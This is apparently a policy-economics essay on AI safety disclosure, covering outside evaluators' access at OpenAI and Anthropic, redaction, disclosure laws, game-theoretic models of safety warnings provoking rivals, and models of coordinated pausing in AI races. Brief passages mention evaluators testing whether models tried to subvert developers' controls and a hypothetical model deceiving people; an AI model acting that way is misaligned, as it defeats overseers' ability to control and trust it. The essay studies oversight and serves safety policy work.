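The limits on which subjects the evaluators can publish about matter most for this comparison. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models, which are the ones the public knows least about. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach about disputes. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

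Critics think the scope is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

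A narrow scope creates the problem of selected tests described earlier. An assessor may report honestly on everything it sees while the developer steers it away from the worst evidence. Transluce's terms partly address this. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions, so readers can hold refusals against OpenAI.

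Goodfire's work is less useful to outsiders. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

### What an evaluator can restore after redaction

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic shows how much readers can learn from a verdict without seeing the evidence for it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

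METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Readers can see some of the evidence, including that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. But that estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

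Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is plausible, because details of how a company doubled its pace would help its rivals, and publishing them could also make the race more dangerous.

But developers with something to hide can also use a legitimate reason to redact as an excuse. In the older economic theory, silence is ambiguous when some senders have no evidence. Redaction can also be ambiguous when some senders have evidence that they should not publish.

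Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of developers have low-risk models and half have high-risk ones. In each group, half hold evidence that would help rivals if published. Low-risk developers redact their evidence only if it would help rivals, while high-risk developers always redact theirs and claim the same reason. Then 25% of all developers are low-risk and redact, and 50% are high-risk and redact, so a developer that redacts has a one-in-three chance of being low-risk. If no developer had a legitimate reason to redact, all low-risk developers would publish, and that chance would be zero.

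If an evaluator reads the redacted evidence and publishes a verdict that is right 90% of the time, a verdict of "low risk" raises the reader's belief in low risk from 33% to 82%, and a verdict of "high risk" lowers it to 5%. The redaction then no longer hides much about the risk, even though the reader still hasn't seen the evidence.

The gain depends on the evaluator's independence. If the evaluator also called half of the high-risk models low-risk, a favorable verdict would raise the reader's belief only to 47%. Developers generally choose their evaluators, and evaluators need developers' goodwill to be invited back, so they may be somewhat lenient even when they are unpaid.

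METR's terms help with a different danger, that a developer might remove decisive evidence without readers knowing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended significantly on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. Similar statements can reassure readers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

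The November conclusions were also partly unwelcome to Anthropic, since METR thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. This suggests that the redactions did not simply protect a favorable story. Readers took the conclusions seriously, and Mowshowitz wrote that they had moved many people toward expecting faster AI progress.

A verdict is a poorer substitute for the evidence when experts could interpret that evidence differently. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. Brinsa notes that the conclusion about the doubled pace was the judgment of most METR staff on the project, which implies that some did not share it. Outside experts might have disagreed too, but they cannot test METR's interpretation against the evidence.

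An earlier review shows that evaluators can judge whether a claim is true separately from whether the developer has supported it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed had it relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake an ordinary reader could not have spotted without the survey responses.

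Evaluations would be easier to interpret if developers first stated their safety claims precisely. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify such claims. Apollo is following this approach at OpenAI, where one claim it will assess is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. That claim is easier to refute than a general assurance that a model is "aligned", because a single clear counterexample would be enough.

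### Do disclosure laws change what silence means?

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

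Under the theory of missing evidence, the duty to assess risks should make a large developer's silence more damning, because the developer can no longer suggest that it never looked without admitting a violation. The ban on false statements also gives developers a reason not to lie even when readers can't check a claim, although the fines are small for companies of this size and someone must first discover the lie.

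But SB 53 leaves much of the choice of tests to the developers. It also lets them redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts material must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason permits, and keep the full text for five years. Like METR's terms for its assessments, the law lets readers know that something is missing, but without an evaluator they still can't tell whether the stated reason is sound.

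New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so it did not require anything developers published in 2026.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for such models began in August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were scheduled to start a year later. Signatories that make the most advanced models send detailed safety reports to the EU's AI Office and, where necessary, publish summaries. A confidential report reveals much less to rivals than publication does, so trade secrets are a weaker excuse for leaving a result out, and the regulator has more reason to suspect that an omitted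 result was bad.

A duty to disclose can also discourage developers from looking for risks. METR has acknowledged this danger and the danger of leaking competitive information, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. METR proposed sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. The low rate of timely reporting in drug trials suggests that compliance is also a problem.

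Cybersecurity has a more encouraging precedent. Since 2023, US public companies have had to report serious cyber incidents within four business days of deciding that investors would care about them. Strauss and colleagues think this rule, combined with strong enforcement, has made reports much more timely and comparable, and they propose a similar rule for AI incidents. Such a rule may work better for incidents than for test results, because outsiders often notice a serious incident and can then ask why the company didn't report it.

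### Why do developers disclose so little?

Trade secrets best explain what Anthropic withheld in November, since it let METR see the evidence. They may also explain secrecy about computing power. Developers may have another reason to be vague about training data, because details could help copyright holders sue them.

Security concerns explain fewer of the omissions. Publishing a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards could cause harm, even if it also proved that the developer had tested them. But that risk gives a developer little reason to hide how many attempts its testers made or how often they succeeded.

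The work of producing evidence is a bigger obstacle for small developers than for large ones. METR's stay at Anthropic took a little over half a person-year, which is trivial for a company of that size. A small developer might struggle to attract or support such a team, and there are probably too few qualified evaluators to meet demand. But the effort involved can hardly explain why a large developer fails to define the terms in its own safety claims.

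The most convincing explanation for that kind of vagueness is that readers do not penalize silence. A clearer definition would usually take little effort and reveal little to rivals, so developers would have a strong reason to supply one if vague claims lost them customers or regulatory approval. The laboratory experiments described earlier also found that people trust silence too much. But real customers may understand that a claim is vague and buy the product anyway because it works.

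IBM's transparency score shows that a large company can disclose far more than most and stay in business. That isn't enough to tell why other developers disclose less, because IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand more documentation, and has fewer frontier AI secrets to protect. A better test would be to watch how customers and regulators respond after a developer starts publishing complete test procedures. If they reward the developer and its rivals soon publish theirs too, readers' indifference was probably the main obstacle. If the rivals still hold back despite the reward, they probably have secrets or bad results to protect.

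## What do rivals learn from a verified safety warning?

A developer that proves its AI model is dangerous may also show its rivals that the model is powerful. Defenders can use the warning to reduce the danger, but a rival that thinks it has fallen behind may speed up.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organizations access to the model so they could fix their software before similar models became widespread.

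Outsiders could check part of the warning. Anthropic described some flaws that software maintainers had already fixed, such as a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. For many others, it published cryptographic hashes, which hide the details but will later let anyone confirm that Anthropic had written them down by April. The hashes can't show that the model found the flaws without human help.

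The announcement also said that Mythos Preview scored higher than any other model on several coding tests. Rivals could have guessed much of this from the vulnerabilities alone. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes the danger to general improvements in the model, which had no specialized training in hacking.

### Did the Mythos warning speed up OpenAI?

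A week later OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model with fewer restrictions on security work. The programmer Willison (2026) described it as apparently OpenAI's answer to Mythos. On April 21 OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" (Ding, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, 2026). OpenAI released its next main model, GPT-5.5, at about the same time and announced a cybersecurity version on May 7 (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

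This sequence does not show that the warning accelerated OpenAI's research. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that the company's program for defenders began in February, and work on GPT-5.5 was almost certainly well under way before April 7. Giving defenders more access is also different from speeding up research. Ding suggests comparing what a rival did after a warning with its earlier plans for computing power and releases. Evaluators working inside a company might be able to make this comparison.

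There is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to news of progress in general. On September 1, 2026, it heard rumors that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. It began working on all the open ones that day and solved one, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, by September 5. The rumors seem to have been exaggerated, since OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company later learned that the mathematicians had solved a related problem. But the rumors contained no safety warning, and OpenAI also wanted to test a much-improved internal model.

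### A model with two audiences

Ding's paper models an AI race between two developers, A and B. A has tested its AI system and knows whether the tests produced proof of a danger. It also knows whether its research is advanced and how much work a report would take, such as checking the evidence and removing details that attackers could use.

A can publish a warning only if it has proof of the danger, and even then it may choose to stay silent. If it has no proof, it must stay silent and can't show that it has nothing to report. A warning proves that the danger exists but doesn't directly show how advanced A is. Defenders respond by reducing the danger, and B then decides whether to keep to its planned pace or accelerate.

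B's gain from accelerating after a warning is v − c − h, where v is the value of an early attempt to catch up and c is the loss B ordinarily incurs by accelerating. The third term, h, is the extra loss B risks by rushing when the danger is real, since an accident would also harm B. In Ding's example, which uses invented numbers, v is 10 if A is advanced and 0 if it is not, while c and h are both 3. B therefore gains 4 by accelerating if A is advanced and loses 6 otherwise, so it can expect to gain only if it is more than 60% sure that A is advanced.

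Dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects. In the example, 20% of developers have proof of a danger, and 70% of them are advanced, compared with 10% of developers without proof. B keeps to its planned pace if it hears nothing. If every developer with proof had to publish it, B would be 70% sure after a warning that A was advanced, and would always accelerate in response.

A's gain from warning is b − k, minus a further loss K if B accelerates. The return b includes A's benefit from a lower accident risk and any outside reward for reporting. The loss k from warning itself varies between developers and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. K is 3 for an advanced developer and 1 for any other, because an advanced developer has a more valuable lead to lose.

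### Why the rival accelerates only some of the time

Suppose the return b is 4. If B never accelerated, every developer with proof and a cost below 4 would warn, whether or not it was advanced. Advanced developers would then issue 70% of warnings, so B would want to accelerate. If B always accelerated, advanced developers would warn only at costs below 1, and others only at costs below 3. Advanced developers would then issue only 44% of warnings, so B would do better to keep to its planned pace.

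In equilibrium, B accelerates with some probability x that leaves it indifferent. Advanced developers warn if their cost is below 4 − 3x, and others if it is below 4 − x. B is indifferent when exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced developers:

0.7(4 − 3x) / [0.7(4 − 3x) + 0.3(4 − x)] = 0.6, which gives x ≈ 0.61.

Warnings trigger acceleration 61% of the time. Among developers with proof of a danger, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others report it. Given the same proof and a reporting cost of 3, a developer that is not advanced warns, while an advanced one stays silent. The rival, B, fully believes that the danger exists, but it takes the warning as weaker evidence of the developer's progress than it would if everyone had to report.

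Ding also analyzes a more realistic version in which B doesn't choose at random. Only B knows its cost of accelerating, perhaps because outsiders can't see how much spare computing power it has. B accelerates when that cost is low, and A can only estimate the chance of this. The main results are similar.

In another possible equilibrium, nobody warns. If the return is 1 or less, B can treat any warning as a sure sign of an advanced developer and accelerate, which makes every developer prefer silence. Ding argues against this outcome because developers that are not advanced have more to gain by breaking the silence, so B ought to suspect that an unexpected warning came from one of them. But real rivals may not reason so carefully, and a developer that has never seen anyone warn can't easily find out how they would react.

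### Do rewards for warnings reduce accidents?

In the example, defenders' response to a warning cuts the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, and acceleration by B raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce risk on average if B accelerates after fewer than 75% of them.

Without outside rewards, this condition always holds in equilibrium. A developer that warns only to avoid an accident must pay the reporting cost and may lose some of its lead, so it would not warn if it expected the warning to make an accident more likely. Its warning therefore shows that it expects the defenders' work to outweigh any acceleration. In the example, the return without a reward is 0.75, and B accelerates after only 11% of warnings.

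Too few developers warn in that case, because each considers only its own losses from an accident, and in the example B would lose four times as much as A. A small subsidy for reporting helps because it leads more developers to warn. But it also makes B accelerate more often, and beyond a certain point raising it further does more harm than good. Accident risk is lowest at a return of 2.475. Above a return of 4.95, the risk is higher than if nobody could warn, and at 7, B accelerates after every warning.

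A regulator that tracked only the published warnings could easily miss this. It would see more warnings, all of them true, and might conclude that the subsidy was working. The mix of developers issuing them would stay the same, because B adjusts how often it accelerates so that exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced developers at any return below 6.6. If only B knows its cost of accelerating, the share of advanced developers rises slightly with the subsidy, but by less than it would if B's behavior stayed the same.

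Ding's guarantee that warnings reduce risk can fail if developers gain from warnings in other ways, such as favorable legal treatment or publicity. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction can advertise how powerful the technology is. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but the guarantee can fail even for a sincere developer if its warnings attract enough customers.

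The guarantee can also fail if a warning protects the developer's own users but the acceleration it causes endangers other people. It also depends on the developer predicting its rival's reaction correctly. A well-meaning developer that underestimates this reaction can make an accident more likely.

### Adding a confidential channel

Suppose developers can also report privately to defenders, without B finding out. Ding assumes that a private report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it cuts accident risk by 2 percentage points instead of 3, and that it returns 3.75 when a public warning returns 4.

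An advanced developer then gives up 0.25 by reporting in confidence, but avoids a loss of 3 if B would have accelerated. It is indifferent between confidential and public warnings when B accelerates after 0.25/3, or about 8%, of public warnings. If B accelerated more often, every advanced developer would switch to the confidential channel. B would then know that public warnings came only from developers that were not advanced, and it would stop accelerating. If B accelerated less often, no developer would use the confidential channel, and B would want to accelerate after every warning. B therefore accelerates after about 8% of public warnings, down from 61%.

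About a third of the advanced developers that report do so confidentially. Advanced developers still issue 60% of the public warnings, so again that share doesn't show how much has changed. More developers of both kinds report, and accident risk falls more than six times as much as with public warnings alone.

The table shows the results for the example. The first five rows are Ding's, and the last three apply Ding's model and numbers to further cases. The last two rows assume that every developer with proof reports it as required and that the requirement does not change which tests developers run. If nobody could warn, the probability of an accident would be 3.6%.

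| How developers report | Public warnings that trigger acceleration | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly, with no reward (return 0.75) | 11% | −0.02 |
| Publicly, with the safest reward (return 2.475) | 37.5% | −0.04 |
| Publicly, with a return of 4 | 61% | −0.02 |
| Publicly, with a return of 7 | 100% | +0.08 |
| Publicly (return 4) or in confidence (return 3.75) | 8% | −0.16 |
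| Only in confidence (return 3.75) | None issued | −0.13 |
| Publicly, under a duty to report | 100% | +0.20 |
| In confidence, under a duty to report | None issued | −0.40 |

The ranking depends on the invented numbers, especially the assumption that acceleration adds more risk than defenders remove. If defenders could cut the risk by 5 points, a duty to publish would reduce accidents even though B always accelerated. The example also makes the generous assumptions that developers fully comply and that testing doesn't change. Even so, it gives a fairly strong reason to offer a confidential channel alongside a public one when developers worry about rivals.

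### When rivals doubt the danger

The rival in Ding's model never doubts that the danger is real. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper listed by the machine learning conference ICML, covers the case where a rival does doubt it. Two AI labs each have a private early warning system, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A warning can look manipulative because a lab might improve its position by frightening its rival into slowing down.

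The paper has two main results. First, in a "hysteresis trap", labs act only at very high levels of risk because they fear losing their position, so even compelling warnings fail to trigger coordinated action. Second, a lab can undermine trust in the evidence it shares by selecting it to make a danger look worse. A warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence for itself.

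The two models describe different failures. In Ding's model, the rival believes the warning and may speed up because of what it implies about progress. In the ICML model, a rival may suspect that the warning is inflated and do nothing about the danger. OpenAI's response to Mythos partly fits both models. Its chief executive's remark about marketing sounds as if it came from suspicion that the warning was inflated, but OpenAI also restricted its own cybersecurity model to vetted users, which suggests it took the danger seriously.

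Together, the two models suggest that a warning is most believable to the rival best placed to catch up, although neither model covers this problem. A rival that can nearly verify a dangerous capability is probably not far behind in research. An outside evaluator that both companies trust could help by confirming the danger without revealing how the AI system works or how well it does on other tasks.

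Less advanced rivals could also verify part of the warning in the Mythos announcement, because confirming that an old flaw in OpenBSD is real takes much less skill than finding it. Rivals can't check every danger this way. If a developer warns that its model deceives people in rare circumstances, for example, a rival may need access to the model.

### Where the assumptions may not hold

The results change if B can't catch up. News that A is advanced then discourages B, because B gains less from accelerating when A's lead is unbeatable. Ding notes that this reverses which developers tend to warn, since an advanced developer now gains when its rival recognizes its progress. Warnings would come more often from advanced developers and would help to deter rivals. Other economists, including Kocourek and Kováč, have studied when a firm can discourage its rivals by revealing its progress.

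AI developers in 2026 seem closer to the case where rivals can still contest the lead. Anthropic wrote in April that it would "not be long" before capabilities like those of Mythos Preview spread. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that people take more risks when they are behind. Players' choices depended on what their opponent had done and on whether they were ahead or behind. Their general attitudes to risk did not significantly predict unsafe choices once the researchers controlled for these factors. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, and the experiment did not test how people react to safety warnings.

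Real warnings often reveal more than a danger, as the test scores in the Mythos announcement did. Suppose that in Ding's example at a return of 4, each warning also revealed whether the developer was advanced. B would accelerate after every warning from an advanced developer and after no others. Among developers with proof, the share reporting it would fall from 18% to 8% for advanced developers and rise from 28% to 33% for the rest. The reduction in accident risk would still roughly double, to 0.05 percentage points, because developers that were not advanced could warn without causing B to accelerate. But the public would hear less about dangers in the most advanced models, and that loss may matter more than the example allows for.

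*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes ways to share evidence of safety problems while revealing less about capabilities. Researchers could show their materials only to vetted people who try to reproduce the result, or register that they are withholding something and release it once the risk has fallen. The paper compares this to drug companies publishing trial protocols and data on side effects but not how to make the drug. Revealing less is harder when the danger is itself an impressive capability. For example, a developer can hide how its model finds vulnerabilities, but it can hardly prove the danger without showing that the model can find them.

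Having more than one rival could raise or lower the chance that a warning leads one of them to accelerate. If three rivals each had an independent 20% chance of accelerating, at least one would do so 49% of the time. But each rival has less to gain from accelerating if it expects the others to do the same. Several developers may also discover the same danger, and each may prefer to leave the warning to someone else.

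Ding also assumes that defenders' work does not make acceleration safer. In practice, a rival might feel freer to speed up once defenders had fixed the vulnerabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a similar effect among several labs. In that model, if audits make safety research more productive, the labs race faster as the risk falls, which offsets 26% to 34% of the gain.

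### Confidential disclosure in practice

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024), which predates Ding's model, proposes a practical counterpart to the model's confidential channel. A clearinghouse would collect evidence that an AI model has abilities with both helpful and dangerous uses. It would receive voluntary and mandatory reports from developers and others, and pass the important ones to people who could prepare defenses. IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* suggests that the US Congress give this job to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a government agency, and require developers of advanced models to report to it.

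The Federation of American Scientists has published a fuller version of this plan, which draws on coordinated vulnerability disclosure in cybersecurity. In that practice, someone who finds a software flaw tells the maintainers privately and normally waits for a fix before publishing the details. Anthropic handled the flaws that Mythos Preview found in much the same way.

But Anthropic's partnerships show how hard it is to keep rivals out. Several partners had used the model for weeks before the public announcement. The launch partners included Google, which develops its own frontier models but was also an important defender because it maintains a widely used browser and operating system. A company can limit what its security staff tell its AI researchers, but other developers may not trust it to do so.

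The clearinghouse proposal has the same difficulty, because one of its aims is to give AI developers, as well as the government, an overview of dangerous capabilities. If developers could tell from this overview that a particular rival had pulled ahead, confidential reports would have some of the same effect as public ones. The clearinghouse could leave out names, but there are so few leading developers that rivals might still guess which one it was. It could also combine reports from several developers before sharing them, or delay the overview until defenders had acted. A delay would at least give rivals less time to catch up while the danger is greatest.

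The United States now has part of a government channel. Executive order 14409 sets up a classified assessment of AI models' cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The order also lets "trusted partners" get early access to frontier models, so the choice of partners will affect what rivals learn.

Biological dangers may be harder to handle this way. War on the Rocks notes that government and industry have no established mechanism for sharing information about them, while the mechanisms for cyberattacks are more developed. A software maintainer can often fix a flaw within weeks of a private report. But if an AI model could help someone make a dangerous virus, no single organization could remove the threat. Preparing vaccines or better screening would involve many more people, and a warning that reached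 all of them would be much harder to keep from rivals.

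## Can rival developers keep to a slower pace when they see each other's progress late?

A developer that hides its progress may avoid provoking rivals to speed up. But developers that want to slow down together need to see one another's progress to tell whether the others have slowed down. How soon they need to see it depends on how dangerous the race is, how much a hidden lead is worth, and how much they trust each other.

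### Does it help to know where rivals stand?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, suggested that a race tends to become more dangerous as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In the model, each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The three cases were teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

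A two-team example with invented numbers shows why. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each team chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. A team's speed is its capability minus s. The faster team wins, and disaster then follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. Each team cares only about winning without a disaster.

If neither team knows any capability, both choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities and one is ahead by 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because at any higher level its rival could win by cutting its own safety almost to zero. The average lead is 1/3, so the average chance of disaster is 67%.

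Knowledge does lower the risk in this example when the lead is greater than 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines this trade-off when rivals may have private information about their capabilities. Learning that they are far apart can make rivals compete less fiercely, while learning that they are close can make them compete more fiercely.

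In these models, the teams learn about each other before making a single choice, so no team can watch a rival slow down and respond. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also studies one-off decisions but allows for commitment. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. Without such a commitment, a company that slows down has to hope that its rivals notice and do the same.

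### When stopping is permanent

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a model of two firms to study why this is hard.

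Both firms develop at the same fixed speed until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk depends only on how far the leader has got. Using existing technology is safe, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

Suppose first that each firm immediately sees the other stop. Once one has stopped, the other continues only while further progress raises its profits at a higher rate than the hazard rate, which is the rate at which disaster arrives. For two firms that are level, these rates become equal at some point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because continuing alone is no longer worth the risk. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes past this point in any equilibrium.

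The ceiling may still be very dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers them at 25% a year. The hazard of disaster starts at 10% a year and grows at 20% a year. The firms stop when the hazard reaches 50%, after about eight years, and by then there is an 86% chance that disaster has struck. If they could commit to a joint stopping date, they would stop after 4.6 years, when that chance is 53%. That date is best only for the two firms, because the model leaves out everyone else's losses.

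Next, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped developing. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and the risk continues, because its rival is still developing. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still developing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet.

If news travels slowly enough, neither firm gains by stopping alone, so there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. For firms with steadily growing profits and a constant hazard, this happens when the average delay is longer than

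(λ − α + β) / (rα),

where λ is the hazard, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and r the rate at which it discounts future profits. In one of the paper's examples, λ is 1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and r is 0.1. If time is measured in years, the longest average delay that rules out an endless race is 15 years.

The firms can tolerate a surprisingly long delay. Racing leads to disaster after one year on average, so news with an average delay of 15 years has only a one in 16 chance of arriving first. The firms are still willing to take that chance because a successful joint stop is worth ten times a firm's current yearly profit, compared with 1.2 times for racing until disaster.

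When detection is fast, every equilibrium in the example ends with both firms stopping, but they may overshoot the ceiling. Each wants the other to stop first, because a firm that keeps going advances a little further before it learns that its rival has stopped. Faster detection makes this gain smaller, while each further day of racing still harms both firms, so they have less reason to hold out.

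Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper bound on the average overshoot. With the numbers in the example, the bound is about 15 days if detection takes a day on average, and about five months if it takes a week. The actual overshoot could be much shorter. The bound no longer applies if detection takes more than about 20 days.

### How better detection can make stopping harder

So far, each firm has known that its rival is rational and would stop if it saw the other stop. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. They measure trust by the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

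Two rational firms can both stop on the same date without waiting for confirmation, or one may stop first and hope that the other follows. In either case, if one firm stops and its rival never does, the firm that stopped gives up its profits from further progress without ending the danger.

Suppose detection takes two years on average and the other numbers stay the same. The possible outcomes then depend on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational. Below 9%, both race forever in every equilibrium. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop together at once, but they may also race forever because neither will stop first. Above 17%, a rational firm does better by stopping first if its rival would otherwise keep racing, which limits the chance that two rational firms never stop. These percentages are low only because a successful joint stop is so valuable in this example.

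Faster detection encourages a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner, but it also encourages firms to break an agreement to stop together. A firm can keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, knowing that the proof will come quickly if the rival does stop. If both firms do this, neither stops.

The table shows the effect in the same example when each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Time is in years.

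| Average detection time | Will rational firms stop together without confirmation? | Does it pay to stop first? | Result for two rational firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | They may | No | They may stop at once or race forever |
| One year | No | No | They race forever |
| One month | No | Yes | The chance that they never stop is at most 38% |

An early stop is therefore possible when detection takes three years, impossible when it takes one year, and possible again, in a different form, when it takes one month. Even immediate detection would not fully solve the problem, because the firms would still be unsure whether a rival that had not stopped ever would.

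This gives some reason to worry about modest improvements in monitoring when trust is very low. It does not justify having developers see less of each other, because the middle zone also contains the outcome in which both race to disaster. The result also depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent. A developer that could restart within a day would lose much less if its rival did not stop too.

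Another important assumption is that the technology stops being dangerous once development stops. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider the case where the danger persists. Firms are then restrained by how fast the hazard grows rather than how high it is. Firms that already face a severe risk race for longer because they have less future profit to protect.

### When developers can slow down and resume

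Developers can usually change their pace, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum). The safety threshold is how capable AI can be without risk given current safety research, and it advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, so two firms that move at speed g can stay on the threshold and run no risk.

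The simplest case is a constant hazard λ above the threshold. Starting from a tie there, and measured against current profits, pacing forever is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)] to each firm, and racing forever is worth 1/[r − (α − β) + λ]. Pacing is at least as good when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth in profits that both firms give up by slowing from full speed to g. If the hazard is lower than this, each firm would rather race, and a firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does.

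In practice, the hazard probably rises as capabilities get further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising one. It summarizes how much the danger reduces the value of a race.

The firms also have to start pacing early enough. If capabilities are already too far above the threshold, the firms lose more than they gain by waiting for safety to catch up, so they keep racing.

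#### The lead gained before detection

Now suppose that a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys the model, after a fixed lag L. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains 1 − g on its rival for every unit of time, so its lead when the rival finds out is

L(1 − g).

For example, if safety advances at half the maximum speed and the lag is six months, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but it can never catch up because both have the same maximum speed. If safety advanced at 90% of the maximum speed, the same lag would give a lead of only 18 days.

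The threat of a race after detection is what deters cheating. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing is impossible at any lag, however short.
- If the effective hazard is at least that high but the hazard never reaches (1 − g)α, pacing is possible only if the lag is no longer than a critical value.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing is possible at every lag, because a firm would not want to race even if its rival never found out.

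These cases cover every possibility when the hazard is constant. When the hazard rises with capability, some situations fit neither of the last two cases, because one is defined by the highest hazard and the other by the effective hazard.

The next table shows the critical lag, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula with invented numbers. Safety advances at half the maximum speed. A year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 82% and lowers its rival's by 33% (α = 0.6, β = 0.4), and the discount rate is 25% a year.

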